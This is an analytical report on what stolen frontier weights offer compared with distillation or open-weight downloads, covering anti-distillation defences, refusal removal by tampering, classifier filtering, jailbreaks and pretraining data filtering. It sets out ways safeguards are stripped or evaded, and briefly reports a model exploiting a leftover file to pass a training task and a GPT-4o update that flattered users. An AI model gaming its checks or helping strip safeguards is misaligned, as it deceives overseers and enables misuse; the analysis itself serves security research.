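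On-policy distillation is already available to developers. Fu, Huang and colleagues describe it as increasingly common and point to public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. Anthropic has accused the makers of those models, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu, of distilling Claude. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes support for the method in a publicly available training tool and reports a trial on a single server with eight Nvidia chips. The three companies still lack a frontier teacher model they can use to score their students' answers.

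### What the hidden reasoning is worth

A model writes its reasoning trace as ordinary text, one token at a time. The provider's software hides the trace from users, but a thief would run the stolen weights with other software and have no reason to hide it. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation from reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms of the problem.

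Anthropic is one of two developers that have measured how much a student gains from seeing the full traces. It trained one student on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), the first solved 80.4% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified and the second solved 71.8%, so the student trained on full traces failed about 30% fewer problems.

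OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) makes a similar comparison, using a GPT-6 Astra-class teacher and tests of cybersecurity skill. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that after the first round of training, the student trained on exact traces generally scored higher than the one trained on summaries. After some light reinforcement learning, it still led when both students could reason at full length, but the student trained on summaries did slightly better when they had to reason briefly. OpenAI also found that traces from purely defensive security work improved the student at offensive tasks.

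Both companies were defending a decision to hide reasoning from paying customers, so they had an interest in reporting a large effect. The one result that favoured summaries makes OpenAI's account a bit more believable. Neither comparison shows how the student would have done with none of the teacher's data, so nobody can tell how much of the 71.8% came from the summaries. Still, the gap of nearly nine points on a programming test is larger than the five points between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark in CAISI's tests, so hidden reasoning could plausibly account for a fair part of the difference between a good imitation and the original.

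Hiding the reasoning has not entirely kept distillers from getting it. Anthropic reports that Alibaba's campaign, the largest it has measured, targeted Claude's reasoning, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek also built systems to collect it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning that began in early July. The operators did not break OpenAI's encryption, get into a database or gain direct access to stored conversations. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

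### How far providers can cut the supply

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated, on "early evidence", that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 percent less data. In Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the company makes a narrower claim, that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower". Distillers can still train on Claude's ordinary answers, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices.

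The learning curve from Thinking Machines Lab gives a rough idea of how much such a cut would hurt a distiller. Its student's score rose by a constant amount each time the data grew by a constant factor, and the company expected ten points from a fivefold increase. At that rate, a student with a tenth of the data would lose about 14 points on the mathematics test, and one with a hundredth would lose about 29. Those would be severe losses, but the estimate comes from a small model on one test, and larger students may learn from less data. The biggest campaigns also collected far more data. One percent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba is still 1.5 million, within the range where the small student was improving. On these numbers, the cut would hurt a small distiller badly and a very large one much less.

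OpenAI reports an even steeper drop in its own tests, in which six AI models tried to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation. According to 新智元, their average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Results like this call for caution because, as Libon and colleagues point out, defences in other areas of machine learning have repeatedly held against a fixed set of attacks and then failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Distillers have months to design such attacks and a strong incentive to do so.

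Distillers can also switch to another model. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after the safeguards spoiled its results, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. According to 许, Anthropic says its defences have also cost it a meaningful amount of revenue from distillers, amounting to trillions of tokens. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that hiding reasoning also hurts honest customers, who pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an autonomous agent is going astray.

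Providers can also alter the answers they send. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which contains a measure that makes the API add descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions. Anyone who trained a student on recordings of those sessions would have the fake tools in their training data. Academic researchers have proposed more thorough methods. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) studies ways to rewrite reasoning traces so that a student learns less from them, and to embed a watermark that would later identify the student.

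Antidistillation sampling, another such method, changes the teacher's probabilities so that it more often picks tokens likely to harm a student's training. It cuts the student's accuracy by about 40% but also cuts the teacher's by about 20%, a loss few paying customers would accept. Libon and colleagues also found that part of this protection is easy to remove. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training made the students significantly more accurate than the original evaluation had suggested.

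In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) propose a way to hinder distillation without lowering the quality of any answer. Software uses random numbers to pick a model's tokens, and a provider could give every account the same random numbers the first time it asks a given kind of question. A single customer would notice nothing, but a distiller who used 400 accounts to ask the same question once each, hoping for 400 independent samples, would get the same answer 400 times.

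In the simplest version of the theory, with K accounts making T queries each, the bound on the student's error shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). The student would then learn no more from fifty accounts than from one. In experiments with a large Qwen3.5 teacher and three small students, the students' accuracy on mathematics and programming fell. A distiller could respond by sending more queries from each account, but heavy use of one account is much easier to spot.

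A thief who runs the stolen weights avoids all of this, because the false tools, rewritten traces and rigged random numbers come from the provider's servers, as do watermarks that the software adds as it picks tokens. A developer could train some defences into the weights, such as a habit of refusing to disclose reasoning, but the thief can still read the reasoning tokens as the model generates them.

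### The thief as distiller

Holding the weights removes the obstacles that an outsider faces in distillation. The thief can query the teacher without limit, read its full reasoning, use the probabilities for every token and have it score a student's own attempts. If the thief first removes the trained refusals, the teacher will also produce examples that a provider would block. Since a frontier model may be too expensive for a thief to run at scale, the thief could use all of this to distill it into a smaller, cheaper model, as developers do with their own models.

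The thief has to run the teacher on its own chips, while a distiller pays the provider to run it. In Thinking Machines Lab's on-policy experiment, the teacher was estimated to use about as much computing as the student, and a frontier teacher would be far bigger than the one in that estimate.

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can do all this too, since the best ones come with their full probabilities and unedited reasoning, and anyone may use them to score a student model's work. A thief's student would therefore beat a downloader's only to the extent that the stolen teacher is better, which in 2026 means a general lead of four to eight months. Compared with someone distilling through an API, the thief saves most in the areas that providers guard hardest, because the distiller gets the fewest usable answers there.

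## Does a thief gain more than a distiller from removing safeguards?

Hacking and biology are among the subjects that providers guard most heavily, but they can't block answers from a stolen model or a distilled one, because both run outside their control. Whether the thief gains more on these subjects depends on what the safeguards were blocking.

### Filters and monitoring stay with the provider

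Many of a model's safeguards can sit outside its weights. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5 for selected organisations, and said both were the same underlying model. They differ in their use of classifiers, separate AI systems that check the traffic to Fable. If the classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic lifts some of these blocks for Mythos 5 customers.

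A thief who copied Fable's weights would therefore effectively have Mythos 5. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call filters of this kind trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests, but it would receive no traffic from a copy running on someone else's machines.

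The provider also loses the power to correct a mistake. Casper and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed in 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that a developer cannot make such a correction to weights that other people hold.

All of this applies equally to a student model, which the teacher's provider can't patch or switch off. The distiller faces the provider's classifiers only while collecting answers, but that can be enough to spoil the student.

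### Refusals come with the weights

The thief has to remove the trained refusals by changing the weights, which is usually easy. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. In every model, at least one kind broke the refusals while lowering the model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth. Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that researchers had trained to resist tampering.

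These models had at most about eight billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. But Casper and colleagues note that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They say that enough further training will undo any model's safeguards.

A model that stops refusing harmful requests is dangerous only if it can still carry them out, and a thief who removes safeguards clumsily could damage that ability. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models complied with harmful requests but may no longer have been skilled enough to help much.

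A distiller has less to remove than a thief. A student refuses only what its maker, or the maker of the open model it started from, trained it to refuse, and distillation can weaken even those refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students from several model families became more useful after learning from a teacher's answers to harmless tasks, but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. Similarly, in *DART* (2026), a project on when models should treat demographic groups differently, the student picked up the teacher's reasoning but not the constraints that had kept the teacher's answers safe.

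Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to models distilled from it. This is true by definition for filters. For refusals it is largely the distiller's choice, since a distiller who wants a cautious student can include the teacher's refusals in the training data. The thief therefore has the small extra task of removing the refusals, so removing safeguards is not in itself an advantage of theft.

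### What the refusals were hiding

Training a model to refuse questions does not remove its ability to answer them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that pretraining gives a model its abilities more or less indiscriminately, and that later training brings them out in a form people can use. The stolen weights may therefore hold abilities that the model does not display, whereas a distilled student learns mainly from what its teacher displays.

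In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a latent ability passes to a student. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then used several published methods to suppress the Korean while keeping the English. A little retraining on Korean text quickly brought the ability back. They then took a new model with random weights and trained it to match the suppressed model's output probabilities. This student learned English, but it improved much more slowly when retrained on Korean, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the language. The same thing happened, with one weaker result, when they kept addition and subtraction and suppressed multiplication and division.

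In another of their experiments, they trained the bilingual model to imitate a model that had never read Korean, until the two gave nearly identical outputs. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the other learned it. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while only one has a hidden ability. A thief gets that ability with the weights, but a distiller has only the outputs, and in these experiments even the full output probabilities transferred very little of the Korean.

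Lee and colleagues also made students that kept part of the original weights, by adding noise to the suppressed model and then repairing it through distillation. The less noise they added, the more easily the suppressed ability returned. A thief's compressed and repaired copy, like the one Brown and colleagues made, would probably keep much of the suppressed ability, because it also retains part of the original weights.

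However, the Korean experiment used models with 100 million parameters, and the students were trained from scratch. In practice, distillers usually start from a model already trained on much of the internet, including many of the same textbooks and security write-ups as the teacher. Such a student has latent knowledge of its own, which the distiller can bring out without the teacher.

### Zhipu gives up on Fable

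Zhipu's abandoned attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills shows how distillers are limited by what a model will display. According to Anthropic, before Zhipu released GLM-5.3, its researchers turned public collections of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises for an American model to solve, so that they could train on the solutions. After giving up on Fable, they collected solutions from another American developer's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Opus 4.6 is an older model that Anthropic says has no safeguards that block hacking requests.

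Fable's weights would have given Zhipu much more than Fable's answers did. In Anthropic's technical document on the two models, Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 on tests such as developing exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a break-in. Fable with its classifiers on performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tests, because Opus 4.8 is answering. So a distiller who asks Fable about hacking is mostly distilling Opus 4.8, while someone who steals Fable's weights gets Mythos 5. Even the slightly weaker Mythos Preview was well ahead of Opus 4.8 in CAISI's ExploitBench results.

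A distiller might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model or its filters to allow what they should block. Anthropic says that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, although AISI made progress towards one in a short test. A distiller would need a jailbreak that kept working unnoticed through many thousands of requests.

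The account of Zhipu's retreat comes from the company whose safeguards caused it, and the retreat may not have set Zhipu back much, because the other American model also had hacking skills to copy. Zhipu has since said that GLM-5.3 comes close to Anthropic in cyber defence, according to KrASIA, though this is Zhipu's own assessment and covers only defence. Blocking distillation from one model helps less when another developer sells a similar model with weaker safeguards.

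### Abilities that pass to the student anyway

Blocking dangerous answers may not be enough, because a student model can improve at dangerous work by learning from other answers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning ability drives performance on nearly every task, so a student that reasons better also becomes better at harmful tasks. It gave no figures and did not describe the experiment. OpenAI's finding that traces from defensive security work improved a student's offensive skills is consistent with this, although defence and attack are much more closely related than, say, ordinary programming and biology.

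*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model in one area of hazardous chemistry.

The unrestricted model is a fair stand-in for stolen weights without their refusals, so the remaining 60% of the gap is an estimate of the thief's lead over the distiller in that test. Suppose, with invented scores, that the open model started at 1 point and the unrestricted model had 6. Distillation would have raised the open model to 3, leaving a thief 3 points ahead. The thief would be 5 points ahead of someone who only downloaded the open model.

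The estimate is rough because it rests on eight tasks in a single field, graded by a language model. The grader agreed with human experts about which of two answers was better 88% of the time, but always choosing the longer answer would have matched their choice 72% of the time. The grader also caught only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. In chemistry a single wrong detail can ruin the result, so closing 40% of the gap in points may close much less than 40% of the gap in successful attempts.

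The models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also date from 2024. The recovered share grew with the strength of the frontier model and the amount of data, so a well-funded distiller today might recover more than 40%. But providers have tightened their safeguards, and Fable now passes most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. Nobody has published a comparable figure for current models.

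The Korean experiment and the chemistry result conflict less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues suppressed a whole language and then trained students that had no pretraining. A frontier provider blocks certain answers but sells the model's reasoning on everything else, and distillers' students are already pretrained on a great deal of text. Such a student can combine public knowledge from its own pretraining with reasoning skills copied from the teacher, which may be most of what some dangerous tasks require.

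A student model cannot learn through distillation what is rare in public text, or a skill that the teacher practised in training but the provider never lets it demonstrate. The thief's advantage over the distiller should be largest in these areas. Exploit development on Mythos 5 looks like an example, since the skill is well ahead of what public models display and Anthropic blocks it almost completely.

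### Can developers make stolen weights less useful?

Developers can try to train a model so that its refusals are hard to remove. Researchers usually measure this resistance in steps, each an adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that when other teams test the defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Anyone who can run a frontier model can easily train it for several hundred steps.

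Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining has worked better, because a thief then has little to uncover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove biology with possible military uses. Their software flagged documents containing two or more terms from a blocklist. The stricter version removed every flagged document, between 8 and 9% of the total. A gentler version, used for the last phase of training, passed flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

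The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests but much worse on questions about the filtered biology, which O'Brien and colleagues used as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge about weapons. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Filtering still limited the recovery of that knowledge after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best earlier defences had lasted.

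Those 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, so the researchers don't regard the number as large. They think a thief would find good training text harder to get than computing power. The collection they used, together with its test questions, reportedly cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. If the thief already has the relevant documents, filtering offers much less protection, though the thief may also have less need for the model.

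Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good on medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent was about 1/30. If the trend continued to frontier scale, a stolen model could be almost useless on a subject that its developer had filtered well, but frontier models are hundreds of times larger than the models tested.

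Developers of biological models already rely on filtering their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Many developers of general language models also filter their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had reported exactly what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

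Filtering has worked less well elsewhere. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model. They conclude that filtering can remove a whole scientific field but does little about narrow topics, or about general tendencies such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filters are costly to run over very large datasets, make errors and can lower the quality of the remaining data.

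Hacking may be the hardest subject to filter because the same knowledge helps people find and fix flaws. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can remove the harmful use without the defensive one. Some developers would not want to remove the ability. Anthropic sells Mythos 5 to organisations that defend software, and they pay for the same ability a thief would want. As long as one set of weights serves both these trusted customers and the general public, with only classifiers restricting what the public can use, the weights must contain that ability.

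O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could get round this in biology by leaving sensitive knowledge out of the model and storing it in a database that the model can access only for trusted customers. Someone who copied the weights would then have to steal the database as well to get that knowledge.

Lee and colleagues propose using distillation as a defence. A developer could suppress a large model's dangerous abilities before distilling it into a smaller one for sale, so that the smaller model never acquires them. In their small experiments, a variant of this method matched perfect filtering of the training data in resisting retraining, and used 60 to 80% of the computing needed to train from scratch. A much lighter version, tried on Google's Gemma-2-2B, made suppressed knowledge about weapons harder to restore but lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly 5%. The developer would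 also still have to guard the original large model, which would retain the dangerous abilities.

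## What can be built by training the original further?

Removing a stolen model's refusals doesn't add to the abilities its developer gave it. Further training could add new ones, such as familiarity with a company's private code or skill at a task the developer never trained for. Companies routinely and lawfully train open-weight models this way, so the evidence on this question is better than on most questions about stolen weights.

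### Ways to train a finished model

Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token in text its new owner has chosen, such as private code or scientific records, mainly to add knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example tasks with good answers, much as distillers train a model on a teacher's replies. Reinforcement learning needs no example answers, only tasks that software or another model can grade.

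All of these can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. Adapters take less. The owner freezes the original weights and trains a small set of new numbers that modify their effect.

Very small adapters can substantially improve a model's performance. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, scored 76% on a test of grade-school mathematics. Training an adapter of 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised its score to 91%, and an adapter of 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with adapters of the same sizes reached only 83% and 84%. An adapter of 120 numbers can't store much mathematics, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the frozen weights. The results of this kind of training therefore depend heavily on the starting model.

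### The original, the student and the fine-tuning service

The distiller can train the student in all of these ways too, with the same data and tools. The thief's advantages are a better model to start from and the time saved by not having to make the student first.

Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of its own model and lets the customer query it. Unlike a distiller, the customer starts from the provider's actual model. But the provider keeps the weights on its servers, chooses which models and methods to offer, and can inspect the examples or close the account.

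That supervision is imperfect. NTIA notes that users have bypassed the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them through an API, and Casper and colleagues cite several demonstrations. A fine-tuning service may therefore be nearly as useful as stolen weights for making a modest change to a model's behaviour, but it is poorly suited to anything like the long training runs that companies now carry out on open models.

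### What Cursor made of Kimi

The best-documented of those runs is by Cursor, whose programming tool was renamed Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). In March 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for programming agents. After users spotted references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, as eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports. Moonshot called Cursor's access part of "an authorized commercial partnership" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

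Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained K2.5 further. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on mostly code, ending with a short round of supervised fine-tuning. It then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside close copies of its own product, updating all the weights. The table shows percentages that Cursor measured, with the developer's own figure in brackets where Cursor gives one. Claude's first Terminal-Bench figure comes from that test's official leaderboard.

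| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the starting point | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

On CursorBench, K2.5 scored 22 points below Opus 4.6, and Composer 2, which Cursor trained from K2.5, scored three points above it. CursorBench is Cursor's own test, made from its engineers' working sessions, and Cursor trained the model in the same software it used for testing. The gain on public tests was smaller. If Moonshot's figure for K2.5 is right, Composer 2 barely improved on SWE-bench Multilingual, and Cursor calls the two models similar on that test. The training clearly made K2.5 much better at the work Cursor cares about and somewhat better at other programming.

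Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, told critics that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, which means Cursor used about three times as much computing to train K2.5 further as Moonshot had used to build it. For Composer 2.5, which followed in May, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* puts Cursor's share at 85 percent, or nearly six times Moonshot's. Robinson was answering people who thought Cursor had hidden its reliance on Moonshot, so he had a reason to stress Cursor's part, but the numbers are plausible for a company that now trains mostly by reinforcement learning.

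In 2024 NTIA observed that customising a model typically takes far less computing than training one, and expected the difference to grow. This is still true of an adapter trained over a weekend, but it was not true of Cursor's Composer, which had to compete with the best closed models. Counting only computing, a thief who wanted to do what Cursor did would save between 15 and 25 percent of the cost.

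But the share of computing is a poor measure of K2.5's value to Cursor. If a model can't program, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce, however much computing it uses. Cursor also gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining, then identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it.

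Cursor considered GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and K2.5 as starting points for further training. GLM-5 scored 42.7 on CursorBench, well above K2.5, but Cursor picked K2.5 after testing each model's knowledge of code, its ability to keep track of many edits to a file, and its running costs. So a thief can't assume that the model with the highest score is the best one to train further.

The case also doesn't cleanly separate downloading a model from distilling one. Moonshot is one of the companies that Anthropic accused in February of distilling Claude, so K2.5 may have been trained partly on Claude's answers. If it was, Composer 2 is an example of how far further training can take a distilled model.

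Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the second model began from the same K2.5 checkpoint and trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it placed third on an outside index of coding agents, run by Artificial Analysis. For its next project, Cursor stopped building on Kimi and announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total computing. In July SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, according to Moon (2026) in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Cursor apparently preferred a model of its own to the best one it could download once it had access to enough chips.

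### How far OpenAI could push gpt-oss

OpenAI ran an experiment similar to Cursor's before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, but to test what a malicious owner could do rather than to build a better product. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on chip time, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. This description also fits a capable weight thief. The researchers removed the larger gpt-oss model's refusals, then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make it as strong as they could in biology and hacking.

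They compared the further-trained gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. In biology the training improved its scores substantially, partly because it stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. It still scored below o3 on every internal test except one, where it led by a single point. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web access. On most of the internal tests, some other open model already scored close to gpt-oss as released.

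The training barely improved the model's hacking. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, and Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that more training in one field added so little.

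OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the altered model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field. OpenAI had an interest in that answer because it was deciding whether to release the model, but it could also push the model harder than most attackers could. The researchers list several reasons why they might have underestimated the danger, including small training sets and simple tools. They also did not alter any rival open models in the same way, which makes gpt-oss look stronger by comparison than it was.

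The comparison with o3 matters most to a thief. OpenAI's staff, using the company's own tools, could not train gpt-oss to outperform o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already been selling for months. Anyone who had stolen o3 would have been ahead in both fields without any further training.

This particular result is now out of date because downloadable models have improved so much. In 2026 Kimi K3, as released, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. That network differs from the ones OpenAI used, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the altered gpt-oss couldn't finish far easier exercises. Wallace and colleagues foresaw that if developers judge each release only against existing open models, a series of small steps could add up to a dangerous model without any single step looking alarming.

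### Does the better starting point stay ahead?

If a thief and a distiller give their models the same further training, the thief's initial lead could shrink, persist or grow, and experiments have found all three.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model and a four-billion-parameter model on the same text, then gave both the same reinforcement learning in mathematics. The larger model scored higher before and after the reinforcement learning but did not gain more from it, so its lead stayed about the same. Adding ten billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining increased the gains from reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the size had. A distiller can therefore make up for some of a student's weakness by choosing the right text.

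The lead may grow at a much larger scale. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to two models, one with a trillion parameters and one with 104 billion. The larger model learned from fewer examples and reached a higher final level of performance.

Other results point to a shrinking gap. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning improves a model only modestly if its pretraining already covered most of the skills involved. It helps most when the model has had only a little practice with those skills, in one case adding more than 22 points on the hardest problems.

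The most direct evidence on distillers comes from *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026). They trained small students on answers deliberately spoiled with antidistillation sampling, a defense that a provider might use. Students trained on mildly spoiled answers did worse at first than students trained on clean ones, but almost caught up after reinforcement learning. The damage lasted only when the spoiling was severe enough to cut the teacher's own score by 86%. Javaheri and colleagues also reconstructed rough reasoning traces from the summaries that commercial APIs provide. After reinforcement learning, students trained on these did about as well as students trained on full traces.

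That makes the teacher's hidden reasoning look less valuable than it did in Anthropic's comparison, where full traces added nearly nine points. Javaheri and colleagues point out that developers, like academics, have tested students immediately after distillation, whereas a serious distiller would keep training. But they used students with at most three billion parameters and tested them on mathematics. The students also differed only in what they had learned from, and a student that starts from a weaker base model may have more trouble catching up.

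Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these findings. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce successes that occur during training. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a stolen model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts and a student solves it in 0.05%. If training allows 16 attempts, the stolen model has a 56% chance of producing a success to learn from and the student has a 0.8% chance, so the student will make almost no progress on problems like this one. On a problem that both models solve half the time, training soon makes both reliable and the thief's lead disappears.

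Qu distinguishes two kinds of model that rarely succeed. Some have all the separate skills but can't combine them, and a few worked examples of combining them may be enough to get them started. Others lack one of the skills, so they need more supervised training or distillation first. Qu tested this on artificial tasks with three small models, and some that had mastered every separate skill still learned nothing because they never produced a complete solution.

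Distillation has a similar limit. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found that on-policy distillation improved every student, but none solved more problems on the first attempt than it had solved in many attempts before distillation. Smaller students stayed further below their teachers. These limits aren't final, since Cursor found that its reinforcement learning raised both the average result and the best of several attempts, though it used an enormous amount of computing.

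So further training will probably erase the thief's lead on ordinary work, where the student already succeeds now and then. The lead should last on the hardest problems and in the areas that providers block, where a student has seen few good examples, but only until a better model becomes available. In the 2024 interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo thought that stolen weights might give an attacker years of advantage. That now looks too long for a rival developer, given a general gap of four to eight months. Moonshot's paper on K2.5 dates from February 2026 and Composer 2 appeared in March, so a skilled team can adapt a model in a few months at most. A thief who works at that speed would still have some of the lead left, while a slower one might finish with a model no better than the next one released for free.

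### What the stolen file leaves out

A thief who copies only the weights gets none of the training process that produced them. Nevo mentioned that thieves would also need the exact architecture, which they can't always infer from the weights, and some expertise in machine learning. He called these "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights. That is reasonable for running the model, but developing it further takes much more.

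Reinforcement learning requires tasks and ways of marking them. Cursor runs its tasks in virtual machines, each a complete simulated computer, and manages hundreds of thousands of them in each cluster. It also keeps a private copy of its product's servers so that the model can practise with the real tools. Marking takes constant attention. In one exercise, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and asked Composer 2.5 to rebuild it, but the model found a leftover temporary file and extracted part of the deleted code from it. A frontier developer has a large private collection of such tasks, along with reward models trained to score answers that software can't check, and the weights file includes none of these.

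A thief can replace some of this by having the stolen model write tasks, grade answers and clean data. Zhipu and DeepSeek used Claude for the same kind of work through the API. The thief can do it without limits on the number or subject of requests, but still has to build the systems around the model. The original training data is harder to replace. Without it, the thief can't tell what the model was already trained on, or redo an earlier stage of training differently.

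The training code and the optimiser state matter less. Public tools exist for training, and the optimiser state is only needed to resume the developer's run exactly where it stopped. It consists of running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight to decide how far to move it next. A thief without it can still begin a new run, and people who train open-weight models normally work without the original optimiser state.

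The thief may also have the wrong version of the model for further training. A developer keeps checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and usually starts new work from an early one. A released model has already been fine-tuned, which can reduce its general ability. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average.

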